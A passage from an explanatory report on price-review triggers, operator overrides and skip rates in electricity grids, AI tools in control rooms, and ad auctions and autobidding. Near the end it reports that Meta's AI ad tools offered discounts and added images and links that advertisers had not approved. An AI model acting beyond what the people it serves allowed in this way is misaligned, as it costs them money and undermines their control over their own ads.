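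On 24 January, staff accepted the prices even though AEMO had told the market at 16:33 that its readings had failed. They were also phoning generators across five states and trying to restore the system, so the lapse may have been due more to workload than to judgement. Five intervals from three incidents are too few to give a dependable miss rate, but they cast doubt on NEMMCO's confidence that staff would normally recognise a wrong input.

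### Why false alarms weaken the review

There were 105,120 five-minute intervals in 2021. The software wrongly flagged 611 of them, or about 0.6% of the intervals with correct inputs, which sounds like a low error rate. But wrong inputs are so rare that even this rate produces mostly false alarms. Let b be the share of intervals with wrong inputs, s the share of those that the software flags, and f the share of correct intervals that it flags. Then:

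Chance that a flagged interval has a wrong input = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

For 2021, bs is 5 in 105,120 and the result is 0.8%. For half the flags to be genuine, the software could raise only five false alarms a year. NEMMCO had designed for something close to this, requiring in its proposal that most flags involve either wrong inputs or the return to normal just after them. On 2004 figures, it expected fewer than eight false flags a year.

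Because only 0.8% of flags are genuine errors, a reviewer who accepts every price without looking is right 611 times out of 616. The actual reviewers were right 613 times. Overall accuracy therefore hardly distinguishes a careful reviewer from one who doesn't look, and a manager has to examine the few genuine errors separately. The reviewers also get little practice at rejecting a price. If five teams shared the work equally, each would see more than 120 flags a year and about one genuine error. Automatic acceptance adds to the problem because an unanswered flag has the same result as a considered approval.

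The 616 flags average fewer than two a day, which is a light workload, but they come in clusters. Between 7:20 and 11:50 on 28 March 2021, the software raised 17 in Queensland. In 16 of them, planned flow on the Terranora link to New South Wales had changed by between 80 and 83 megawatts, against a threshold of 80. AEMO attributed these to negative prices, which make it worthwhile for the optimisation program to waste power as heat in the lines. A flag for a real error that morning would have looked much like the others.

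### Errors the triggers could not see

The triggers missed the most expensive interval of 24 January. WattClarity describes how a limit on Queensland's network, calculated with bad data, rapidly cut the output of many power stations there. The state's price rose to $2,173 in the interval ending 16:35 and to $15,000 in the next. The second rise easily passed the price test, but planned flow on the main link to New South Wales had moved by only 23 megawatts, below the threshold of 240, and the interval does not appear among those the triggers flagged. After an interval is flagged, later ones also stay under review until staff decide on it, so a reviewer who had investigated the 16:35 price could still have reached the $15,000 interval.

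Tasmania had a similar case three days later. While the cable's protection scheme was off, the region's raw price rose from $1,279 to nearly $1.9 million, but flow on the cable changed by only 78 megawatts, below the check's threshold of 190. A rule that flagged any raw price far above the market cap would have caught this interval regardless of flow.

The triggers also miss lasting errors, because they respond only to change. NEMMCO foresaw this and proposed letting staff mark later intervals by hand, but that helps only if somebody has noticed the error. In August 2016 a faulty sensor in Queensland fed false readings into dispatch for nearly 13 days, or more than 3,600 runs. According to AEMO's *Scheduling Error Incorrect SCADA for 7145 Feeder* (2017), the correction began when an energy trader phoned to ask about a limit that was affecting dispatch. AEMO replaced the reading with the state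 estimator's value less than three hours later. The trader's company had a commercial reason to look closely at that limit, and outsiders with such a reason can be a useful check if the operator takes their calls seriously.

The triggers also ignored the prices of reserves, the spare capacity that AEMO buys to keep the grid's frequency steady. NEMMCO had wanted to include them but dropped the idea after consulting the industry. In 2022, two wrong inputs affected reserve prices. That August, a new version of the dispatch program also began using default values to calculate how much reserve the grid needed. The defect had passed AEMO's testing and an independent certification, according to AEMO's *NEM Dispatch Engine constraint calculation error 10 August 2022*.

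### Moving the thresholds

AEMO had already concluded from the 2020 results that the triggers raised too many false alarms to be effective. It relaxed the thresholds for the Terranora and Heywood links in July 2022.

The successful catch of June 2021 shows how such a change can let faulty inputs go unflagged. The interval ending 12:15 triggered a flag because flow on Terranora changed by 80.5 megawatts, just over the threshold of 80, and AEMO was not sure that the bad readings had caused the change. The next interval triggered a flag because flow on Heywood changed by 153 megawatts, against a threshold of 150. Flow on no other link changed enough to trigger a flag during the four faulty intervals. If both thresholds had been only 5 megawatts higher, the software would have flagged none of the four, even with a raw price of nearly $1.4 million.

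AEMO also dealt with the blind spot on reserves in its *Automated procedures for identifying intervals subject to review* (2023), which took effect in December of that year and includes triggers for reserve requirements. In March and April 2026, line outages in northern New South Wales pushed those requirements above the 500-megawatt threshold for long periods, so the high values were genuine. By 7 April, AEMO's software had sent 6,650 automatic notices in 2026, or nearly 70 a day, according to *Amendment of FCAS Thresholds in the Automated Procedures* (2026). Each flagged interval produces more than one notice, so there were fewer flags than notices. After strong complaints from the industry, AEMO doubled the threshold to 1,000 megawatts on 28 April.

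A wider revision followed. AEMO's *Effectiveness of MII Procedures* lists a review of 2024, published in December 2025, and a review of 2025, published in July 2026 with a supplementary review of the decade from 2016. AEMO (2026) consulted from June on the price parameter X, the reserve thresholds, and the flow thresholds for the links from New South Wales to Queensland and Victoria. The consultation also covered a new link to South Australia and temporary thresholds for abnormal conditions. AEMO issued its decision on 23 September 2026, with changes in two stages.

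Temporary thresholds directly address the cause of the surge in notices in early 2026, since AEMO knows about scheduled line outages in advance. Raising X would remove many flags that arise when prices pass through zero, but it would also miss some real errors. For example, an X of $100 would remove the South Australian flag of 5 January 2021, because the $205 change would be below the new $300 limit, but a real error of the same size would also go unflagged. The annual reviews are slow to inform these choices because they come out between about six months and a year after the year they cover.

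### One forecaster and 34 power plants

Some wrong inputs cause physical harm before a price review could finish. Australia's dispatch program uses a forecast of what each wind and solar farm could produce five minutes ahead. AEMO makes these forecasts itself, but its *Semi scheduled generation dispatch self forecast assessment procedure* explains that owners can supply their own, following a trial that began in 2018. Many owners buy theirs from specialist companies.

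On 19 August 2025, one of those companies updated its software, and from 11:45 the forecasts for 34 plants wrongly fell to zero. The dispatch program then gave the plants targets of zero and scheduled other stations to replace their output. But the plants kept generating, which created a surplus of about 1,550 megawatts, according to AEMO's formal declaration, quoted in *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* (McArdle, 2025). McArdle explains that the plants were free to keep generating because a wind or solar farm has to hold its output down to the target only when AEMO has imposed a cap.

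Too much power on the grid pushed its frequency above the normal upper limit of 50.15 hertz at 11:52, and the frequency peaked at 50.21 hertz at 12:06. It was outside the normal band for about 19 minutes, according to the AEMO quarterly report reproduced in WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025).

The forecasting company found the fault and withdrew all its forecasts. AEMO's software then switched automatically to AEMO's own forecasts, while staff bought extra reserves to bring the frequency down. AEMO's forecasts had been available from the start, but the software switched only when the company's forecasts were missing, and a forecast of zero counted as valid. A ban on zeros would not work, because solar farms produce nothing at night. Comparing the two sets of forecasts would probably have exposed the fault, because 34 plants rarely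 lose all their sun and wind together at noon.

AEMO called the event a system-level failure beyond its control. That fairly describes the software update, but AEMO's own program accepted the zeros. Afterwards AEMO kept the affected plants on its own forecasts until it was satisfied the risk had passed, and the company changed how it releases updates. A staged release is an obvious precaution, since the surplus would have been about 140 megawatts if the company had first tried the update on three average-sized plants.

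## Grid dispatch and the operators who depart from it

Even when its readings are correct, a dispatch program works from a simplified description of the grid, so control-room staff sometimes have good reason to change its answer. Each change costs money, and the mathematics of dispatch makes that cost fairly easy to calculate. The benefit is much harder to measure because it often consists of avoiding an accident.

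### The calculation and the price of caution

Let c be the price of a station's power per megawatt-hour and p its output in megawatts. With n stations, the program looks for the outputs that minimise this sum:

Total cost per hour = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₙpₙ

The stations' outputs must add up to demand, each station must stay between its minimum and maximum output, and the flow on each line must stay within its limit. Real programs add other conditions, such as reserves and limits on how fast each station can change its output.

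Suppose demand is 120 megawatts. A cheap plant offers 100 megawatts at £20 per megawatt-hour, and an expensive one offers 100 megawatts at £60. The program takes all 100 megawatts from the cheap plant and 20 from the expensive one, at a cost of £3,200 an hour. Now suppose the cheap plant's only line to customers can carry only 70 megawatts. The expensive plant has to supply the other 50, and the cost rises to £4,400 an hour.

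If the limit is correct, the extra £1,200 an hour protects the line. If somebody typed in 70 when the line could safely carry 100, the money is wasted. The program applies the limit in either case, and the cost is the same.

A cautious operator falls between these extremes, setting the limit a little low in case something goes wrong. Each megawatt taken off the limit costs £40 an hour, the difference between the two plants' prices. If an overload would do £12 million of damage, a precaution costing £1,200 an hour is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of an overload in that hour by more than 1 in 10,000. Experience is a poor guide to risks this small, because an operator could take the precaution or leave it out for a year and quite possibly see no overload either way.

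### How operators change the result

At PJM, the dispatcher's choice among the program's solutions matters most when one shows a reserve shortage, because approving that solution raises prices. PJM's *System Operations Report* (2026) lists eight approved shortage cases, including two for consecutive five-minute intervals on the evening of 2 June.

Operators can also correct the demand forecast. The same report mentions thunderstorms that hit the east of PJM's region much harder than forecast, cooling the air and reducing demand. An operator who sees the storm on radar may reasonably enter a lower figure. In the example without the line limit, adding 10 megawatts to forecast demand would cost £600 an hour, because all the extra power would come from the expensive plant.

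The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) makes such corrections both on the day and the day before. In 2025, during the hours when demand left over after wind and solar was highest, its corrections were larger in the hour-ahead and 15-minute calculations than in the five-minute one, according to CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026). This suggests that the operators were partly adding a safety margin, since the earlier calculations leave more time to arrange extra supply. If they had only thought the forecast too low, they would presumably have corrected all three by similar amounts.

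Day-ahead corrections by California's grid operators have since fallen sharply. After the day-ahead market closes, a further step lines up enough capacity to meet forecast demand, and operators can raise the capacity target. They raised it by an average of 835 megawatts in July 2025 but only 125 megawatts in July 2026, according to Hildebrandt's *Department of Market Monitoring report* (2026) to CAISO's board. They made no adjustments in May 2026 and adjusted the target on just two days in June.

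On 1 May 2026, the market began buying a new product called imbalance reserve, which covers much of the same uncertainty. It cost about $10.6 million in its first three months. The later step still secured about 1,500 megawatts of upward capacity in CAISO's own area, much as it had a year earlier. The margin that operators used to add by hand seems to have moved into the market's rules, where everyone can see its price. Three months is a short trial, and the two summers may have differed in other ways. Still, when operators keep overriding a program in the same direction, that is a reason to check what the program lacks.

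The most direct override is an instruction to a particular power station, which CAISO calls an exceptional dispatch. These instructions covered 134,011 megawatt-hours in March 2026, or about 180 megawatts around the clock. CAISO attributes 45% of the volume to planned transmission outages, 25% to tests of generating units and 12% to voltage support. Most of the volume therefore came from foreseeable work that the market program did not handle, rather than from staff correcting the program's errors. CAISO reported lower volumes of 85,761 megawatt-hours in April and 99,720 in May.

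### Five per cent off a line limit

Operators can also change the limits the program must respect. CAISO's *Section 10 Market Manual Adjustment* gives several reasons, including safety margins, faulty telemetry and mismatches between the day-ahead and real-time calculations. These reasons are sensible, but a small change to a limit can have a very large effect on prices.

If demand in the example rises to 168 megawatts and the line limit stays at 70, the cheap plant produces 70 megawatts and the expensive one 98, so the next megawatt would cost £60. An operator then lowers the limit by 5%, to 66.5 megawatts. Even with the expensive plant at its maximum of 100, customers need 68 megawatts over the line. No solution meets every condition, so the program exceeds the lowered limit and adds a penalty to the price. If the penalty is £2,000, the customers' price jumps from £60 to £2,020. Each plant's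 output has changed by only 2 megawatts, and the line is carrying less than its true limit.

PJM often lowers limits, typically by 5%, and its default penalty for breaking one is $2,000 per megawatt-hour, according to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets. Monitoring Analytics judges that penalties based on these reductions are wrongly applied about 94% of the time. On PJM's 500-kilovolt lines, the program broke a limit in 8,920 cases in the first half of 2026, up from 1,865 a year earlier, mostly during Winter Storm Fern in January. PJM had lowered the limit in 95% of the 2026 cases.

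Penalties of all kinds accounted for $14.75 of the average real-time price of $72.54 in that half-year, compared with $5.32 of $51.75 a year before. No other component contributed as much to the increase. The penalties come to about $5.97 billion when multiplied by all the power that customers used. That total does not measure waste, because some penalties arose at unreduced limits, and nobody was billed that amount, because buyers purchase most of their power a day ahead at separate prices.

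PJM has a plausible reason for wanting a margin, since flows change between runs. The monitor objects that PJM should not lower limits without much better analysis, including of how a line's real capacity changes with conditions and how long the high flow will last. A line can usually carry more in cold weather, and more for ten minutes than for a whole day. An operator who lowers the limit by 5% without checking these things may be adding a safety margin that the line already has.

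### Counting skips in Great Britain

Great Britain publishes daily data on grid operators' departures from the cheapest available power. Companies trade power and tell the National Energy System Operator (NESO) what they plan to produce. NESO then adjusts those plans through the Balancing Mechanism, in which power stations and batteries name a price for producing more or less. The merit order ranks the available sources from cheapest to most expensive. A skip occurs when NESO's control room passes over a cheaper available source and uses a more expensive one.

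A skip differs slightly from an override because British engineers choose many of the units themselves, so they may skip a battery without rejecting any program's instruction. Software can also cause a skip. Since December 2023, NESO has used a conventional optimisation program, the Open Balancing Platform, to instruct batteries and small units, and one command can send hundreds of instructions. When NESO investigated skips, it listed the platform's own solutions among the possible causes.

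NESO's *Skip rates* explains the calculation, which the consultancy LCP Delta first developed. It looks at each five-minute period separately, starting with everything that every unit could have provided. It then leaves out, in stages:

- extra output offered by wind farms
- power that the control room could not have reached in time, or that a full line made unusable
- actions taken for system reasons, such as relieving an overloaded line
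- volumes that would have meant reversing an earlier instruction
- plants that need more than half an hour's notice

Suppose the control room needs 100 megawatts. One battery offers 40 at £70, another offers 60 at £80, and a gas plant offers 100 at £95. The merit order would use both batteries. If the engineer takes the first battery and 60 megawatts of gas, the skipped volume is 60 megawatts and the skip rate is 60%. If the second battery were behind a transmission line already at capacity, the method would exclude it and the skip rate would be zero.

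That percentage is the post-system-action rate, which divides skips by the actions taken to balance total supply and demand. NESO also publishes a rate that divides the same skips by all actions, including those taken for system reasons. With another 200 megawatts of system actions in the example, this second rate would be only 20%, so a quoted skip rate is ambiguous unless the source specifies which one it is.

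Some skips are unavoidable. A battery may be unable to sustain its output for long enough, or a more expensive plant may be needed to control local voltage, the kind of control that failed in the 2025 Iberian blackout. An engineer may also accept a more expensive action now because it lowers the total cost for the day. The exclusions remove many of these cases but not all. In 2025, for example, the method still counted units that NESO was holding ready to correct sudden changes in frequency.

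### The fall in the skip rate

In 2024, leading battery developers complained in an open letter that the control room was ignoring their batteries and using more expensive gas plants. NESO accepted that skip rates were too high. It gave engineers a display that shows when they are skipping a cheaper unit, trained them to use it, and put more staff on balancing. Monthly figures in *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy* (Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues, 2026) show that the post-system-action rate has fallen since then.

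| | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 43% | 41% | 38% | 42% | 39% |
| 2026 | 31% | 29% | 30% | 31% | 30% |

The average skip rate for batteries alone fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform*. The rate for pumped storage, which stores energy by pumping water uphill, fell from 59% to 49%.

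Kirk Wilson and her co-authors credit better control-room tools. This is plausible, but NESO changed several things at once and had no second control room for comparison. Most of the progress also came before 2026. Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, reports in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* that the overall skip rate was already down to 32% in December 2025. He thinks the easy gains are largely over.

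NESO's target for 2026 looks modest. In February, *Skip Rate Reduction Target* (Dyke, 2026) set an average skip rate of 30% for January to June, when the January rate was already 31%. Many companies had asked for batteries to be skipped no more often than fossil-fuel plants, but Dyke declined to set a target for each technology. NESO publishes each technology's rate and has promised to investigate outliers.

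### Why battery owners still complained

In September 2026, Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* seemed to contradict NESO's good news. Modo, an energy market analysis company, found that batteries had offered more than twice as much volume from June to August as in the previous summer, but NESO had accepted almost exactly the same amount as before. Battery income was also unchanged, at £64,000 a year per megawatt, although gas prices were about 50% higher.

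Both accounts can be true. They cover different months, overlapping only in June. NESO reports an improvement over 2025, and the battery rate had stopped falling during 2026.

Modo compares what NESO accepted with everything the batteries offered, while the battery skip rate is the share of energy cheap enough to use that NESO did not accept. Suppose batteries offered 1,000 megawatt-hours one summer and 2,000 the next, and NESO accepted 200 each time. The accepted share would halve from 20% to 10%. The skip rate would stay at 37.5% if 320 megawatt-hours were cheap enough in both summers, but it would rise to 50% if that volume grew to 400 in the second.

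Modo's figures therefore don't prove that the control room got worse. NESO needs a limited amount of extra power, so it cannot accept twice as much just because batteries offer it. But expensive gas should have made more of the batteries' offers competitive, so the owners had reason to expect NESO to accept more of them. Charging had also become more expensive, which may have raised the prices the owners asked.

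NESO's own summer figures may not settle the question, because NESO was changing how it calculates the rate. From 25 June 2026, the calculation included new data from storage units. NESO also planned to exclude units under contract to provide certain reserves, and to treat wind and solar offers differently. These changes should make the rate more accurate, but they could also change it even if nothing changes in the control room. NESO could avoid this confusion by publishing a few months of results under both methods.

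### When skipping the cheapest unit saves money

Following the merit order, which takes the cheapest offer first, can itself be expensive when batteries sit behind a full transmission line. Suppose a windy region is producing 50 megawatt-hours more than its line can carry. Holding back a battery's output there is priced at £40 per megawatt-hour, and holding back a power station's at £60. The battery looks cheaper, at £2,000 instead of £3,000.

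But the battery still has its energy, and its owner sells it again for the next half-hour. If the line is still full, NESO has to pay another £2,000 to stop the same energy from flowing, and after three rounds it has spent £6,000. Using the power station would have cost more in the first half-hour but less overall. NESO calls this repetitive re-trading and describes it as a rational response to the market's incentives, not malice by the owners. Kirk Wilson and colleagues estimate that it added between £58.2 million and £97.9 million to costs in 2025.

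An engineer who foresees the repeat payments may pass over the battery, and NESO records this as a skip. Engineers have made different choices, so battery owners cannot predict how the control room will treat them. NESO consulted until 26 November 2026 on a shortlist of remedies, which includes turning down power stations before storage behind a full line, and limiting how often it calls on a battery while the line stays full. Either rule would replace individual judgement and let owners plan, though a fixed order would sometimes be wrong as well.

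### What the skip rate leaves out

If batteries have a much higher skip rate than gas plants, or one unit has a much higher rate than similar ones, somebody should find out why. But the skip rate is a poor measure of whether the engineers' decisions were good.

One weakness of the skip rate is that it counts energy and ignores cost. Passing over a battery for a plant that is £1 more expensive counts the same as passing it over for one that is £100 more expensive. In the earlier example, skipping 60 megawatts cost £900 an hour, or £75 for the five minutes. If the gas price had been £81, it would have cost £5 for the same five minutes, and the skip rate would still have been 60%. NESO has been working on an estimate of cost, which would give customers more information than the percentage does.

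The rate also doesn't account for information engineers may have lacked. Suppose a battery offers 50 megawatts but holds only enough energy for ten minutes. An engineer who can't see its charge might sensibly choose a gas plant that is certain to last the half-hour. New rules required storage owners, by 5 November 2026, to report how much energy they can deliver or absorb. This should prevent some skips and make the remaining ones easier to judge.

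A more serious problem is that the skip rate doesn't count the times an engineer should have overridden the merit order but didn't. An engineer who follows the merit order and causes an overload has a skip rate of zero. Engineers under pressure to reach zero might stop taking precautions that look expensive on an ordinary day, and the display that warns them of each skip could add to that pressure. This is not an obvious danger at NESO's target of 30%, but it is a reason to be careful about lowering the target.

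Outsiders cannot fully check the exclusions either. The control room itself identifies which actions it took for system reasons, and the main rate excludes those actions. NESO says it cannot release the underlying data on network constraints, partly because of rules on market-sensitive information. It has been developing a separate measure of skips behind transmission lines that are at capacity, which would cover some of what the main rate leaves out.

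A fairer test would examine a sample of departures to establish what the engineer knew, what following the merit order would have cost over the whole day, and what risk the departure removed. It would also include some occasions when the engineer followed the merit order, to look for cases where the engineer should have overridden it. Warehouses and shops are easier to study this way because mistakes there do little harm and similar decisions recur every day, whereas nobody can rerun an afternoon on the national grid to compare decisions.

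Such reviews would also have to be selective, because the control room took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, or over four a minute, according to Dyke. NESO hired the consultancy Baringa to look for the causes of skips in a project that ended in April 2026. The project used machine learning to analyse past human decisions, not to help make new ones.

### AI tools in the control room

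By late 2026, grid control rooms used machine learning mainly for forecasting, while language models were mostly in pilots and proposals. In North America, real-time decisions belong to operators certified by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, described its use of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One machine-learning tool forecasts how much charge the state's batteries will hold, and another forecasts demand from large customers that can vary their consumption. Both forecast up to a week ahead and average the results of several models. Staff use them to investigate problems in the market.

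ERCOT was also developing a tool to detect suspicious prices, most of which it had traced to wrong inputs. Its existing checks followed fixed rules, and some errors had gone unnoticed for more than six months. Early results suggested the new tool would find causes faster. A tool like this is a fairly safe place to start because a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but doesn't change a power station's output.

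ERCOT listed language models only as a possible tool for searching manuals, summarising readings for operators or recommending emergency measures, including cutting off some customers. It also listed their weaknesses, such as limited training data on power systems, poor adaptation to the laws of physics and a lack of safeguards. ERCOT also faced practical obstacles, as much of its data was incomplete or scattered, few staff had the right training, and NERC's security standards made it hard to use cloud computing.

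In 2025, the California ISO (CAISO) piloted a language-model tool that helps staff manage outages of grid equipment. Its *California ISO 2025 Year in Review* describes the pilot as a collaboration with the software company OATI. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot*, OATI first held months of listening sessions with more than 200 CAISO staff, then trained its models on past outages and operating procedures. An OATI representative said the tool was meant to cut operators' overhead and was not really making predictions.

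Proposals for more ambitious tools still leave people in charge. *A Roadmap Towards Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems* (Zhang and Xie, 2025) proposes that language-model agents run established engineering software under human guidance. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) presents generative AI as the next stage of control-room technology and notes that even ordinary weather can set off a large number of alarms. The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

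None of these accounts describes a language model sending targets to power stations on its own authority. But whether a model advises or controls depends on how much time the human has. If a model had drafted every balancing action that NESO took in June 2026, one person approving them around the clock would have had less than 13 seconds for each. A machine-learned forecast can have even more influence if it feeds straight into the dispatch program, because it takes effect without anyone having to accept it.

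Regulators have begun to worry about this influence. New York audited utilities' use of AI and warned of a "growing dependency" that creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). A month later, an expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement of a whole industry, but the article also names outputs that nobody can audit as a constraint on wider use.

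The complaint matters because every method in this section for judging overrides depends on good records. Engineers can rerun a conventional dispatch program with the same inputs to see what it would have done without the operator's change. A language model may give a different answer the second time, so a utility would need to save what the model received, which version was running, what it recommended and what the operator then did. It has to start keeping these records before anyone needs them. NESO, for example, cannot calculate comparable skip rates for the period before December 2024 because it had not kept all the necessary data.

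## Ad auctions: allocation by price and prediction

Grid engineers can inspect and replace a single instruction, but an online ad auction ends in a fraction of a second, too quickly for anyone to step in. People set budgets, targets and limits beforehand and mostly see totals afterwards. The auction's rules are conventional software, but machine-learned models supply the predictions that help decide who wins.

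### One auction, step by step

Suppose somebody opens an app with space for one ad. The platform first collects ads from advertisers who want to reach this kind of person and still have money to spend. It may leave out an advertiser whose ad the person has just seen. A model then predicts how likely the person is to click on each remaining ad. The platform multiplies each prediction by the advertiser's bid for a click, shows the ad with the highest score and charges the winner.

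Advertiser A bids $2 for a click, and the model predicts a 3% chance that its ad will get one, so A's score is 6 cents. Advertiser B bids $5 but has a predicted click rate of 1%, so it scores 5 cents and loses. In a second-price auction, a common design, the winner pays the lowest price that would still have won. A needed a score of 5 cents, so it pays 5 cents divided by 3%, or about $1.67, if the person clicks.

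Suppose the true click rate for A's ad is 2%. Its score should have been 4 cents, and B should have won. If the same error recurs in a million auctions, A gets 20,000 clicks, while B would have got 10,000. Judging by their bids, A's clicks are worth $40,000 to A, and B's would have been worth $50,000 to B. The platform also loses revenue, collecting about $33,300 from A instead of $40,000 from B.

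Advertiser A has no reason to complain, since it pays less than it bid, and advertiser B only sees that business is slow. The platform can discover that the model overrates A's ad by comparing its predicted clicks with its actual ones. It is harder to discover that the model underrates B's ad, because the ad rarely appears and so produces little click data to correct the estimate. A platform can collect more of this data by occasionally showing ads that would have lost the auction.

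Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, adds a term for the quality of the ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give its formula:

Total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The action may be a click or something else the advertiser wants. Most advertisers on Meta set a budget and let the platform bid for them. Meta's machine learning then controls every number in the formula, and the advertiser sees none of them.

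### Pacing and late data

Pacing is the automatic adjustment of an advertiser's bids so that its budget lasts for the planned period. The software usually multiplies all the advertiser's bids by one number, the bid multiplier. If spending falls behind plan, it raises the multiplier, and if spending runs ahead, it lowers it. Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, note that engineers use the same kind of controller to regulate heating. A simple version looks like this:

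New multiplier = old multiplier + 0.5 × (planned spending − reported spending) / planned spending

Suppose a campaign plans to spend $10 an hour and actually spends $10 times the multiplier. It has been spending $4 an hour when the software starts to correct it. The table shows hourly spending if reports arrive promptly and if they arrive two hours late.

| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
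|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt reports | $4.00 | $7.00 | $8.50 | $9.25 | $9.63 | $9.81 | $9.91 | $9.95 | $9.98 |
| Reports two hours late | $4.00 | $7.00 | $10.00 | $13.00 | $14.50 | $14.50 | $13.00 | $10.75 | $8.50 |

When reports arrive promptly, spending approaches the plan without exceeding it. When they arrive late, spending matches the plan in hour 2, but the latest report still shows $4, so the software raises the bids again. Although the software follows the formula correctly at every step, the campaign overspends by $15.75 between hours 3 and 7 and then falls below plan.

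If the software made smaller corrections, closing a tenth of the reported gap each hour instead of half, it would avoid the overshoot despite the late reports, but the campaign would still be spending only $7.92 in hour 8. A rule that stops the campaign when its budget runs out would also act late if it relied on the same reports. At $14.50 an hour, the campaign would spend another $29 during a two-hour delay.

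### Meta's overspending fault of April 2023

Facebook's advertising system began to overspend at about 2 am on Sunday 23 April 2023, according to Gizmodo. Advertisers saw money leaving their accounts and rushed to pause their campaigns. Search Engine Land (2023) reported that Meta's status page showed a "Major Disruption" in ad delivery, and MediaPost's *System Glitch Causes Significant Facebook Advertising Overspend* reports that Meta marked the problem resolved at 7:40 pm Eastern time. AdExchanger, a trade publication, wrote that the misspending lasted only a few hours and estimated it at tens of millions of dollars, and probably hundreds of millions.

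The size of the fault is disputed. Silicon Republic reported that Triple Whale, a data company, looked at about 2,300 US shops and found average spending 147% above a typical Sunday, "with nothing to show for it". Meta's system can by design exceed a daily budget by up to 25%, and a spokesperson quoted in gHacks' *Meta's ad system glitch leads to overspending fury* (2023) said there was no sign that it had gone beyond that.

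Both statements could be true of the same shop. Suppose its daily budget is $1,000 but it normally spends $400, because the software finds few customers at a good price. If spending rises by 147%, it reaches $988, which is within the budget but mostly wasted. This cannot explain every complaint, since Gizmodo mentions reports of advertisers charged more than double what they had agreed to pay. But it does show that a budget is a weak safeguard, because the software can stay within the daily limit and still waste most of the money.

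A cost cap, which limits what the software may pay for each result, seems to have worked better. MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch* reports that campaigns with cost caps escaped the fault, though it gives no measured comparison. The claim fits what Meta told advertisers in answers reproduced in Value Added Resource's *Facebook Ads Glitch Sends Brands Into Panic* (2023). Meta said the fault was more likely to affect campaigns aimed at results such as app installations, purchases on other websites or return on spending. In such campaigns the software has to judge what each showing of an ad is worth. The chief executive of Varos, another data company, told MediaPost the result was a "bidding war for nothing".

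Meta also said that its reports to advertisers still showed actual spending. An advertiser could compare these reports with its own sales and see that something was wrong. Some large brands took advantage of the confusion by starting campaigns while their competitors were pausing theirs.

Advertisers' refunds took much longer than stopping the loss. Meta announced on 2 May that some accounts would receive compensation, and the first refunds came on 12 May, 19 days after the fault. Many advertisers were still waiting more than a month after the fault, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*. Bloomberg's reporters, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Yet Another Bug in Facebook Ads*, could not tell why some businesses received more than others. Meta blamed an automated system but declined to explain what had gone wrong, so advertisers could not judge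 whether it could happen again.

In November 2026, *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Meta's AI advertising tools had offered customers discounts even where advertisers had turned promotions off. An unwanted discount can cost a shop money on every sale, and neither a budget nor a cost cap would prevent it.

The month before, advertising agencies had complained that Meta's tools were adding links, translations and AI-made images to ads without permission, and one agency, Exverus, withdrew live ads. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) reports that new terms would make advertisers responsible for such changes from 30 October. After publishers complained, Meta delayed its AI terms to 20 November but did not change the division of liability, according to *Meta delays its AI terms to November 20* (Rijo, 2026).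 Terms like these give advertisers a strong reason to check every ad, but give the company that can repair the software a weaker reason to fix it.

### When bidding programs react to one another

In automated bidding, the advertiser states a goal, such as getting as many purchases as possible for no more than $2 each, and a program chooses every bid. The platform or an outside company may run the program, according to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024). Each program's bids affect the prices other advertisers pay, so the programs keep reacting to one another.

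Paes Leme and colleagues explain why such a program may bid more than an ad space is worth. Suppose an advertiser wants at least $1 of value for each $1 it spends. The program first bids the true value of each space and wins two, worth $8 together, for $7. That leaves $1 to spare, so the program raises all its bids by a sixth and wins a third space, worth $7, for $8. The advertiser has now paid $15 for $15 of value, which still meets the target.

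This can leave the market worse off. Suppose two advertisers have that same target. The first space is worth $100 to advertiser A and nothing to B, so A wins it for free. The second is worth $1 to A and $100 to B. A's program has $100 to spare and multiplies its bids by 110, so it bids $110 for the second space, outbids B, and pays $100 for something worth $1. B cannot outbid A without paying $110 for a space worth $100. A has received $101 of value for $100, so both programs are within their targets. The two spaces have produced $101 of value, when they could have produced $200.

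In theory, the loss can hardly be worse than this. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) recounts a 2019 proof by Aggarwal and colleagues that second-price auctions of this kind always deliver at least half of the best possible value, measured by what advertisers would be willing to pay for the spaces they win. The proof assumes an equilibrium, where no program can do better by changing its own bids. *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions* (2023) points out that the loss in real markets could be much smaller, because the proof covers every possible market, including very artificial ones. Still, *Tight Inapproximability* calls the guarantee "hardly reassuring" for an industry with yearly spending above $1 trillion.

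Real programs may never reach an equilibrium. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) cites a proof that finding a pacing equilibrium in second-price auctions belongs to a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method. But *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) cites two results that extend the guarantee of half the best value to programs that adjust their bids in certain gradual ways, whether or not the bids ever settle.

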